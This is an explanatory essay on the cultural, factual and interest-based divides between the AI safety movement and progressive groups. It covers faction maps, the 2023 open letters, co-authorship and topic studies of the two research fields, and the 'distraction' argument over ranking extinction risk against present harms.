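# Cultural barriers between tech-industry AI safety communities and progressive communities

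## The two communities and what a cultural barrier is

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, online forums and campaigners, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, whose main worry is that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Progressive communities are people and groups outside that network who organise on the left around labour, race, gender, climate, civil liberties or corporate power. Both want governments to restrain AI companies, but they have found it hard to work together. A common explanation is that they are divided by culture, in that they talk differently, come from different places and distrust each other's allies. They also disagree about what AI will do and sometimes stand to gain from different policies, and these differences are competing explanations. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, with some from Britain.

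### The AI safety community

The oldest part of the community grew up online. *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen's primer for journalists, begins its history around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists who hoped to overcome the limits of human biology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a teenager on the list, wanted machine superintelligence as soon as possible. Within a few years Yudkowsky came to fear it, and in 2001 tried to work out how to build a friendly one, but never found a satisfactory answer. Yudkowsky's blog later grew into LessWrong, a forum devoted to better reasoning, whose regulars call themselves rationalists. In the 2010s it was one of the few places where people discussed human-level AI as a real prospect, and some of its readers went on to try to build it. Greg Brockman, now president of OpenAI, reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group at a previous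 job.

Effective altruism (EA) supplied much of AI safety's money and many of its people. The movement uses evidence and quantitative reasoning to find how to do the most good, and it began among Oxford philosophers who wanted to help the very poor. Over time its leading thinkers gave more weight to people not yet born, and many adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. For a longtermist, existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) outranks almost everything else, because extinction would prevent all the good that might have followed. By 2019, in Justen's account, the movement's leading thinkers had made rogue AI their top concern. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made AI risk an official focus in 2016 and has since given more than $530 million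 to the cause. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

Some of that money went to Washington. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (Bordelon, 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*).

Other members of the community work inside the AI companies. Seven senior OpenAI staff, who reportedly did not trust their leaders to take safety seriously enough, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. The community has argued about Anthropic ever since. People close to Yudkowsky tend to think it is hypocritical for building what its founders call dangerous, while people close to Open Philanthropy are more inclined to see it as a cautious competitor that can set standards for the industry and warn governments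 in time.

Protesters were the last group to join the movement. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined, and its members' concerns grew to include job loss and the concentration of power. Groups such as PauseAI began to campaign in public. In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race met outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. One speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Berkeley organisation most closely tied to Yudkowsky. His presence was notable because that circle had long treated persuading the public as a distraction.

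### The progressive side and a map of the factions

The progressive side has no such shared origin. Its longest-standing specialists work in AI ethics, which studies discrimination, labour, privacy and accountability in AI systems already in use. The field took shape in the mid-2010s, and Justen credits 2016 research on racial bias in facial recognition and prison sentencing tools with energizing it. Timnit Gebru, one of its leading figures, studied bias in AI systems at Google until 2020, when the company fired her, according to Justen. The field has its own conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and its own institutions, such as the AI Now Institute.

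AI populists, who are newer to the subject and more interested in elections, are campaigners, mostly on the left, who treat AI as a question of who holds power and wealth. Axios' *AI+ Government* described two of them in Congress in spring 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders was calling on Democrats to refuse money from super PACs, the committees that can spend without limit on American elections. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who wants a moratorium on new data centres, held up jars of brown water at a hearing and said they came from a Georgia county where Meta had built a data centre. According to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026), Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was saying by October that the effort to make a leading AI super PAC "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby, was having an impact.

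Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, has drawn a map that sets these groups beside their rivals. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, distinguishes six:

| Faction | Outlook | Part in the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI means abundance; one federal law should override state laws | Super PACs with venture-capital and OpenAI money |
| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic; the leading labs need binding rules now | Super PACs with money from Anthropic and its staff |
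| AI Ethics | AI systems discriminate | Influence, but no political spending |
| AI Populists | The trouble is who controls AI | Super PACs with money from tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors |
| MAGA Populists | Big Tech is a danger, to children among others | Votes against data centres |
| Pragmatists | Concerned with the wording of bills | No political spending |

In Gage's view, the AI Populists differ from the other five because they start by asking who has power instead of what AI is. They can therefore campaign against AI companies without having to predict what the technology will become.

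Several progressive groups, most clearly the unions, fit the map badly. Gage's *AI Factions* (September 2026 edition) reports that two teachers' and professors' unions fund a populist campaign group called the Guardrails Alliance. The actors' and writers' unions are fighting over consent and payment for the work that companies use to train AI, while the building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has not reconciled these positions. Climate and racial justice activists have no faction of their own. The populists include climate costs among their grievances, and the ethics researchers study racial bias. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Fight for the Future defend online privacy, which puts them at odds with child-safety campaigners who want websites to check their users' ages. Some progressives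 also seek unexpected allies on privacy. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) found Casar looking for common ground with libertarian lawmakers on surveillance.

The map is open to dispute on other grounds. The Higher Ground Institute describes its work as helping progressive organisations use new technologies, so the map shows the view from one side of the divide. Justen, whose employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, drew a different map from a position nearer the other side. It merges the ethics researchers into a single left-leaning camp that objects to AI's water use and copyright violations as well as its biases. The camp is called "Bluesky AI", after the social network. Whether the populist left and the ethics researchers count as one group or two thus depends somewhat on the observer's position. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*,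 distinguishes three factions by their vocabulary. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for American public radio, warns against reducing the argument to two opposing sides.

The division between safety people and populists is also less clear than the six categories suggest. In September the Guardrails Alliance's largest donor was an OpenAI employee, who had given $200,000. Gage classes the group as AI Populists, but the campaign-finance tracker that supplied the figures labels it "pro-safety", along with the committees that receive money from Anthropic. Gage complains that this label hides the factions, but it may equally be that some donors belong to both.

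Gebru left Google in 2020, and Anthropic was founded in 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In March 2023, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Bordelon's report on the Washington fellows came out on 13 October 2023. The Senate rejected a proposed moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, but President Trump signed an executive order against such laws that December. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a donation that Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* placed within the safety movement's political fundraising. Stop the AI Race followed in March 2026. In June 2026 rival AI donors fought over a New York congressional primary (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief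 executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and the midterm elections took place on 3 November 2026.

### Telling a cultural barrier from other trouble

A cultural barrier is a difference in norms, language, identity or trust that makes joint work hard even where goals overlap. Disagreements about facts can look much the same from outside, as can conflicts of interest, in which one party would gain from a rule and another would lose. If the difficulty would remain once both sides agreed on the facts and wanted the same law, at least some of it is cultural.

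Some disagreements about AI are about facts. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, transformative in the way that electricity was, and they reject talk of an impending superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario popular in safety circles, predicts something far stranger. If the two teams agreed about what AI will do, they would have little left to argue about. Justen notes that they have nonetheless written a piece together on where they agree and where they differ. Writing an article is easier than running a campaign, but this is some evidence that people with very different forecasts can cooperate.

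The building trades provide an example of conflicting interests. An electricians' local and a group campaigning for a data-centre moratorium could accept the same figures on jobs, water and electricity bills and still want opposite votes from the county board. Their conflict ends only when they want the same law. It can continue without any difference in manners or vocabulary, since both may belong to the same labour movement.

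Humans First, an advocacy group that grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, may have run into a cultural barrier. It wanted left and right to campaign together for limits on AI, and in the spring of 2026 it had a head of "left coalition". By August it was presenting itself as the voice of conservatives and Donald Trump's base. In the *Washington Examiner*'s *From effective altruists to MAGA*, an organiser named Kremer said the joint effort was "a great idea" in theory, but "our lexicon is different" and so was the way each side worked. If Kremer is right, the barrier was cultural, because both sides already wanted AI companies restrained. It is an imperfect example, since the split ran between left and right rather than between AI safety people and progressives. The *Examiner* also reported doubts that the explanation was so simple, and pointed to the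 project's early funding from Open Philanthropy.

Money often complicates the test in this way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, are the safety movement's most influential donors and were both early investors in Anthropic. A union organiser could agree with either of them on the facts and the text of a bill and still wonder which company it would favour. The investment itself is a matter of interests, but the suspicion it creates is a matter of trust and may outlast it. Moskovitz reportedly moved an Anthropic stake worth more than $500 million into a separate non-profit vehicle in early 2025, yet the complaint about investors continues.

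Language causes a different problem, because people who use the same words may not discover until late that they want different laws. Gage's September edition includes a glossary of words whose meanings differ between factions. "Safety" is about extinction to the AI safety community, and about bias and discrimination to ethics researchers. "Accountability" means model evaluations (tests of what an AI system can and will do) to safety people, and antitrust cases and subpoenas to populists. Two campaigners could agree on an accountability bill in a meeting and then send their lawyers different drafts. The resulting dispute looks like bad faith, although it began as a misunderstanding and has become a real disagreement over policy.

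### The puzzle

Both communities want AI companies restrained, and effective altruists lean left in the movement's own surveys. Their opponents on the right see them as part of the left. The Bull Moose Project, a right-wing group, claims that effective altruist organisations have spent $6 billion in support of Democrats and left-wing causes. Yet a former Biden official told Politico that in Washington "on the left they think EAs are the devil". The official said that people in Silicon Valley place them "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", the senator best known for attacking large banks and technology companies.

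That comes from one anonymous official, who was talking specifically about effective altruists and about Washington. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, says the usual reaction outside the two places is "Who are you guys?" The strongest hostility may therefore come from a fairly small group of staffers, researchers and writers who know what effective altruism is. But they are the people who draft bills and decide which organisations sign a joint letter.

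The commentator Anton Leicht calls AI safety advocates perhaps the "least left-aligned, most pro-technology camp" among the tech right's adversaries. In Justen's account, the typical safety advocate likes technology in general and enjoys riding in driverless taxis. The left-leaning camp tends to despise AI products more than safety advocates do, even though safety advocates think those products may end the world.

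Not all of the left's published complaints are about culture. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused EA think tanks of using their access to the Biden White House to push a hawkish line on China, an objection that would no longer apply if the policy changed. The Nation (2026) condemned Anthropic's super PAC for spending over $1.6 million in the last week of a North Carolina primary to help an incumbent against Nida Allam, a progressive challenger who had promised to take on the AI lobby. That was a disagreement about who should be in Congress. The objection from the British campaign strategist Chris Rose is harder to classify. In *A Strategic Opportunity On AI*, Rose (2026) shares Amodei's aim of slowing the development of AI models, "only not on his terms", and proposes a halt to data-centre construction instead of steps the companies would choose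 themselves. He is partly disputing which measure would work and partly refusing to let an AI executive set the agenda.

Other complaints give anyone who accepts them a reason to keep away from effective altruists, even if they agree on a bill. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reported older charges of "white Western saviorism" and of a preference for abstract mathematics over structural problems.

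Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that EA people in Washington stood out for "talking about a whole different topic, in a whole different style". The difference in style is cultural, but the difference in topic may not be, because lawmakers have limited time, and someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility has reason to use it differently from someone who thinks it is science fiction.

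## Which harms count and which come first

The difference in topic that Hanson noticed in Washington was most visible to the public in the spring of 2023, when two open letters warned about the future of AI. Researchers who studied AI's present harms responded to each letter within days.

### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter of 28 March called for a pause in training all systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols.

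The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published through the institute that Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and that unelected technology leaders should not decide such matters. But they wrote that the letter dealt with none of the harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media were reproducing old forms of oppression, and a few people were accumulating power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including migrants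 facing automated border controls, gig workers, and artists whose work companies had taken. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Mitchell directed the complaint at Hinton himself in May, after he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. She told Fortune (2023) that he had not spoken out when Google forced out Gebru, and was now skipping over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

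On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed, so the two communities did not split cleanly over the statement. The next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the fast.ai site, argued that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent, since people using AI recklessly or maliciously would be able to do whatever damage a rogue AI might do, and much sooner.

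The two sides met that week on the American news programme Democracy Now!, in a segment titled *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*. Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discriminatory AI, described false arrests in Detroit after facial recognition software misidentified people. Petty said that women had been warning about such harms for years and that the "mostly white men" now talking about future risks had not listened. The presenter asked Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, whether talk of extinction was a distraction. Tegmark supported everything Petty had said, and compared choosing between the two concerns to giving up on cancer prevention because it distracts from stroke prevention. He then said that extinction could come within years and that afterwards "all these other issues cease to even matter", and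 immediately appealed for people to work together.

The remark is hard to fault logically, but it fits poorly with the earlier comparison to cancer and stroke. Those diseases are roughly equal in importance, whereas an event after which nothing else matters would outrank every other concern. A listener who worked on false arrests could reasonably conclude that her own cause came second.

### How far apart the researchers work

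The letters came from a few prominent people, who may not represent their fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often ordinary researchers in the two fields work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, scored each author from that author's papers, and linked any two authors who had written a paper together. They excluded authors with only one paper in the collection, which left 4,564.

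Homophily is the tendency to work with people in one's own group. The study measured it as the share of ties that stay inside a group, which was 83.1%. The published percentages fit together exactly if, in every 1,000 ties, about 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers and 169 join one of each. On those counts, 469 of the 638 ties involving safety researchers stay within their field (73.5%), as do 362 of the 531 involving ethics researchers (68.2%).

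If researchers chose co-authors at random, about half of the ties would be within a group, compared with the actual 83.1%. About 55% of the people at the ends of these ties are on the safety side and 45% are on the ethics side, so the expected share is 0.55² + 0.45². Cross-field ties would make up the other half, but they make up 17%, so researchers co-author across fields roughly a third as often as they would by chance.

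This overstates the separation, because the method creates some of it. The method labels authors by the keywords in their papers and links two authors only if they have written a paper together, so a shared paper pushes both towards the same label. Two authors who had each stuck to one field could never form a cross-field tie, because anything they wrote together would count for both. Each of the 169 cross-field ties must therefore involve someone who had used both vocabularies. These people make up 51% of the network, and the calculation seems to assign them to whichever side they lean towards. If they counted as a third group, random mixing would keep only 38% of ties inside groups, and the observed figure would change as well. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors, which rules out chance but does not remove this effect.

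Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the links between the fields are fragile, with 5% of papers responsible for over 85% of them. Their detailed results count authors instead, and place the best-connected 5% on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the best-connected 5% were still on 86.4% of the paths. A few well-connected people hold most of this network together, regardless of field. Ethics researchers are not close to one another either, as 15.0% of pairs inside ethics can reach each other within five steps, compared with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs.

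The sample excludes preprints, company reports and online forums, so people who write about AI safety only on LessWrong do not appear in the network. Adding them would probably increase the measured separation, since they presumably have few co-authors in ethics. Counting citations might reduce the measured separation, because researchers can use the other field's work without writing with its members.

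Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined what the papers are about. They covered 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years, and had a language model sort each one by its title and abstract. Safety rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 (34 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (1,282 papers). Ethics stayed between about 5% and 7%, and safety overtook it in 2025. The two kinds of paper describe very different things:

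| Feature of the abstract | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Mentions race | 0.4% | 10% |
| Reports a study of people | 1% | 11% |
| Uses evidence from systems in use | 1% | 5% |
| Relies on automated measurements | 94% | 69% |

Only eight safety papers mention race, and six of those treat it merely as an attribute of a dataset. None names Black communities.

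Some of the contrast follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics research as the study of harms to people and groups, so a high share of ethics papers was almost certain to mention such harms. They also told the model that catastrophic risk alone did not count as a social harm, so a paper on preventing an engineered plague could be counted among the 89% of safety papers that mention no harm to people. They usually classified studies of social bias in language models as ethics, and they acknowledge that this partly explains the absence of race from the safety papers.

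To get around this, they looked separately at the words each abstract used. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the others had found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, work badly for speakers of African American English, but even these appeared as ethics papers. This is better evidence than the headline percentages, because a safety filter that works badly for some speakers seems to be a safety problem by anyone's definition.

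The study read only abstracts, so it measures what each field puts forward and can miss what it does. A researcher who tests a filter on different groups, for example, may report this only in the body of the paper. The coding is reasonably sound. A second language model agreed with the first on 85% of papers about whether the abstract mentioned social harm, and one of the authors reviewed 131 disagreements across all the main labels and sided with the original model in 96. These checks would have missed errors that both models made. The least reliable judgement was whether a paper's interest in safety or ethics was serious enough to include it, where agreement beyond chance was only moderate. These limitations could not plausibly close a gap between 11% and 78%, but they could change a count as small as eight.

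Like race, catastrophe is nearly absent from AI safety conference papers. In the sample, 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, deal with controlling rogue systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Almost three-quarters of the safety papers concern interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training (teaching it to behave as intended). Fear of catastrophe motivates some of that work, and other research on catastrophe appears in reports and forums outside the sample.

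The two studies define safety differently. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's on 4,317 papers, and agreed with 81% of the ethics labels but only 27% of the safety ones. Roytburg and Miller had counted work on making any machine-learning system robust as safety. Many of their "safety" researchers may have nothing to do with the AI safety community, so the 83.1% figure partly describes engineers and ethicists in general.

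### The distraction argument

Two fields can work separately without quarrelling. They have a reason to quarrel if one gains at the other's expense, and many critics of AI safety believe that this is happening. Their case, the distraction argument, has four premises:

1. People and institutions have a limited amount of attention, money and time to spend on AI.
2. Extinction through AI is speculative, whereas discrimination, exploitation and surveillance are happening now.
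3. Talk of extinction really does move attention away from the harms that are happening now.
4. Powerful people and companies gain from the move.

If attention is limited and has moved towards speculative harms, people being harmed now have lost out, whoever benefits. The claim that powerful people benefit adds a motive, which turns a complaint about priorities into a reason for distrust. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this claim in Scientific American, where they accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

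Hardly anyone denies that attention is limited. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, a forum post listing the safety side's usual retorts, concedes the point. The dispute is over what existential risk takes attention away from. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, pointed out that worry about extinction might draw people away from subjects unrelated to AI, and might also make them notice AI's other dangers.

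Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online surveys between February and June 2024, they divided 10,800 people in the United States and Britain into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different dangers of AI.

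The headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower people's belief that AI could cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first survey. One result favored the critics. In the second survey, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third survey, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it.

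This is good evidence against the idea that frightening people about the future makes them care less about the present. But the critics are mostly worried about institutions. A survey respondent can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a legislative committee with time for one AI bill has to choose, and so does a foundation with a fixed budget. The participants also answered after a single set of headlines, while the critics object to years of coverage and lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview of risks, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the agenda of regulators. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

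Evidence about institutions is thinner and mixed. In Silva and Oduro's data, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and papers focused on race from 17 to 69, so work on present harms did not shrink as safety grew. At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, however, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%, and nobody knows how fast ethics would have grown without the rise of safety. Companies' own safety policies support the critics more strongly. Silva and Oduro report that most of these policies set thresholds at which the company must act on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. In government, discrimination was receiving attention in mid-2023, while the extinction statement was in the news. On the same programme as Tegmark, Petty listed an executive order on racial equity and statements by three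 federal agencies about discriminatory algorithms.

The premise about who gains has had the most attention from philosophers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it from articles and blog posts in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and draws the attention of companies and politicians to systems that do not yet exist. They accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth than fear of extinction, and it may explain the fear as well. Executives signed the extinction statement, but so did many academics and others with nothing to sell.

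Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and the paper shows only that critics have not proved their causal claims. But it also mentions that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, shared the critics' view that AI's current problems deserved full attention, which is awkward for them. A company has reason to talk about the present if it wants to avoid rules on future systems, and about the future if it wants to avoid rules on present ones.

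### How the assumed probability changes the ranking

Calling a risk speculative does not settle how much it matters. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) states the principle that most people in AI safety rely on: the worse a possible disaster, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher, was replying to a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering. He argues that the burden of proof falls on those who want to set the risk aside, because wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously.

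Suppose a foundation can make one grant (the numbers here are invented). It could pay for audits of hospital software that underrates the needs of Black patients, which would almost certainly save 400 lives. Or it could pay for safety research that reduces the probability of extinction, *p*, by one part in 100,000 of its current value. With eight billion people alive, the research would save 8,000,000,000 × *p* ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 × *p* lives on average.

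| Assumed probability of extinction | Lives saved by the research, on average | Lives saved by the audits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,000 | 400 |
| 0.5% | 400 | 400 |
| 0.01% | 8 | 400 |

If the probability is 5%, which Hoes and Gilardi cite as the median estimate in a survey of machine-learning researchers, the research has ten times the expected benefit of the audits. If it is 0.01%, the audits have fifty times the expected benefit of the research. Two people who value every life equally and calculate correctly will still make opposite grants if they disagree this much about a probability nobody can measure.

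The answer depends just as much on how far the research reduces the risk. If the grant reduces it by one part in ten million instead of one in 100,000, the research is the better choice only when extinction is more likely than not. Counting future people, as a longtermist would, shifts the result toward the research. With a thousand future lives for each person now alive, the break-even probability drops from 0.5% to 0.0005%, and the research is a better choice than the audits on almost any assumption.

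That last step invites an objection philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count for so much, anyone can justify any demand by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are nowhere near tiny. This is a fair answer to someone who accepts 5%, but it doesn't address the doubts of someone who thinks the figure is baseless. Price concedes that such estimates are rough, but says decisions about risk always rest on rough estimates by experts. His own example shows how rough they can be. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed at a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

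Priorities also depend on urgency. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% may still prefer to stop false arrests this year if they expect to have time to deal with superintelligence later. Tegmark did not expect to have that time, because he thought extinction could come within a few years. These disagreements are about facts, so better evidence about AI could in principle reduce them.

### Linked injustices and the refusal to rank

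Evidence would do less to persuade someone who objects to ranking harms at all. Many progressives take an intersectional view of injustice, in which race, sex, class and other sources of disadvantage combine in people's lives and so have to be understood and fought together. *What Makes Outreach to Progressives Hard*, a 2021 post by a former head of the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School, sums up the popular form of this view by quoting the poet Audre Lorde, who said there is "no such thing as a single-issue struggle". The post infers that people who hold this view will be suspicious of any narrow priority. For example, an AIDS charity that puts education and condoms ahead of treatment may prevent more deaths for its money, but it passes over people who are already ill.

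The post's evidence is slight and comes largely from the experience of failing to get progressive law students to donate to recommended charities. The post is mostly about global poverty. It is also meant to describe the most common objections, which are not necessarily the best ones.

A better argument for refusing to rank harms is that they interact, so the value of repairing one can depend on another. Suppose engineers removed the facial recognition errors that led to the false arrests in Detroit. Police who also used the software to identify protesters, as Petty says they do, would then have a better tool for watching the same communities. Whether the repair helps depends on what limits the police face. "Bias" and "surveillance" therefore cannot be ranked separately, and the sums in the grant example would give the wrong answer because they treat each benefit as independent.

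Gebru and colleagues also wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say in decisions about it, and a ranking of harms made by researchers and donors excludes them from the start. Silva and Oduro take this further by drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, white and bourgeois, as representative of all humanity. On their reading, the definition of AI safety determines whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias. They argue that Black people already live with catastrophe, because anti-Black racism justified slavery and colonialism and its effects continue.

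Their figures fit that reading but do not establish it. Specialisation would produce much the same counts, because a paper about the inner workings of a language model usually mentions no victims of any kind. They also quote Tegmark's remark as a sign of the movement's attitude but leave out his support for Petty and the appeal to work together.

Progressive critics sometimes rank harms themselves. The reply to the extinction statement called other risks "much more urgent", and Gebru and colleagues asked people to focus on present exploitation "instead". A safety advocate could hope to change either judgement by showing that dangerous systems were closer than the critics supposed. That would not resolve the intersectional objection to ranking. Even if both sides agreed that the risk of extinction was 5% and wanted the same law, critics who held this objection would still ask why a single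 danger should come before all the others. The objection is therefore much closer to a cultural barrier than the dispute over probabilities is.

Refusing to rank one injustice above another does not have to keep the two sides apart. People who hold this view have no reason to exclude extinction, as long as it isn't ranked first. Readers of the 2021 post discussed how this might work. One expected progressives to see the far future as a "luxury problem", while another suggested starting with algorithmic bias and moving from there to a future in which AI has even more power.

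### Replies from the safety side

The usual reply is that nobody has to choose. Yoshua Bengio, who appeared with Tegmark and Petty, argued that rules for monitoring AI and controlling access to it would help against every kind of risk, and that a democracy destabilised by disinformation would be less able to deal with an existential risk. Price thinks regulators limit themselves by attending to only one kind of risk. Some critics of AI safety start from present harms and reach nearly the same conclusion. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that work on present problems, such as military misuse, would also reduce the longer-term dangers. The digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch also takes long-term risks seriously, though Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, see analytic weaknesses in arguments from superintelligence.

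How far a law can address both groups' concerns depends on the law. A duty to disclose training data and model designs would help people investigating discrimination and might help people investigating dangerous capabilities. A pause on systems above a certain power would do nothing about software that hospitals and police forces already use. It is also harder to support work on both kinds of harm when they compete for the same budget.

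Some of the retorts listed in the forum post accept the need to choose and defend putting extinction first. One is that extinction would affect everybody, while present harms affect fewer people. Another is that discrimination is already illegal, while few rules deal with extinction-level threats, so another hour of a legislator's time might achieve more on those threats. The second argument is more useful because it is about what extra effort would add. But it depends on existing laws working, and Petty's cases from Detroit happened despite decades of US civil rights law.

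Some effective altruists also complain that the hostility has run mostly one way. They say they can find many public attacks by ethics researchers on AI safety and few in the other direction, though they admit that they may see a biased sample. The tone of the 2023 exchanges supports their complaint. Gebru and colleagues called longtermism "a dangerous ideology", whereas Tegmark and Bengio asked for cooperation. Bengio also denied having ignored present harms, and pointed to his work since 2016 on the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI centred on ethics and social injustice.

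The ethics researchers complained of slights that are harder to document than insults. Mitchell objected that Hinton stayed silent when Gebru lost her job. When *Rolling Stone* asked Hinton about the risks that Gebru had raised, he answered that digital intelligence overtaking humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". He put this politely, but it could easily sound like contempt to people who had lost jobs over the subject he ranked lower. Some of them also hold safety researchers partly responsible for the harms, since many safety researchers had worked in or alongside the companies that built the models. Petty agreed on air that the two sides should collaborate, but said that cooperation "has not been lacking" among people who work in ethics and that the companies had fired them.

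## Habits of language and argument

Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that digital intelligence overtaking humans was a more serious threat than bias. This could be taken as a comparison of two risks or as a slight to the people who study bias. In 2018 the blogger John Nerst described a general form of this misunderstanding when he wrote about a quarrel between the podcaster Sam Harris and the journalist Ezra Klein over Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his work on race and IQ. Quillette (2018) noted that Harris and Klein seemed to disagree about little. Neither would say whether genes help explain the racial gap in test scores, neither supported Murray's social policies, and both thought that nobody should silence him. Nerst read the quarrel as a dispute over whether the subject belonged to science or to politics.

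### Decoupling and contextualizing

Decoupling means judging a claim apart from its associations and uses, and contextualizing means judging it together with them. *Cognitive decoupling and banana phones* (Keer, 2019) quotes Nerst at length on the difference. A decoupler thinks that saying "by X I don't mean Y" is enough to oblige everyone else to consider X by itself. Scientists, engineers and analytic philosophers learn to decouple as part of their work, because an experiment works by isolating one variable. Novelists, journalists and politicians depend on associations and don't believe a disclaimer removes them.

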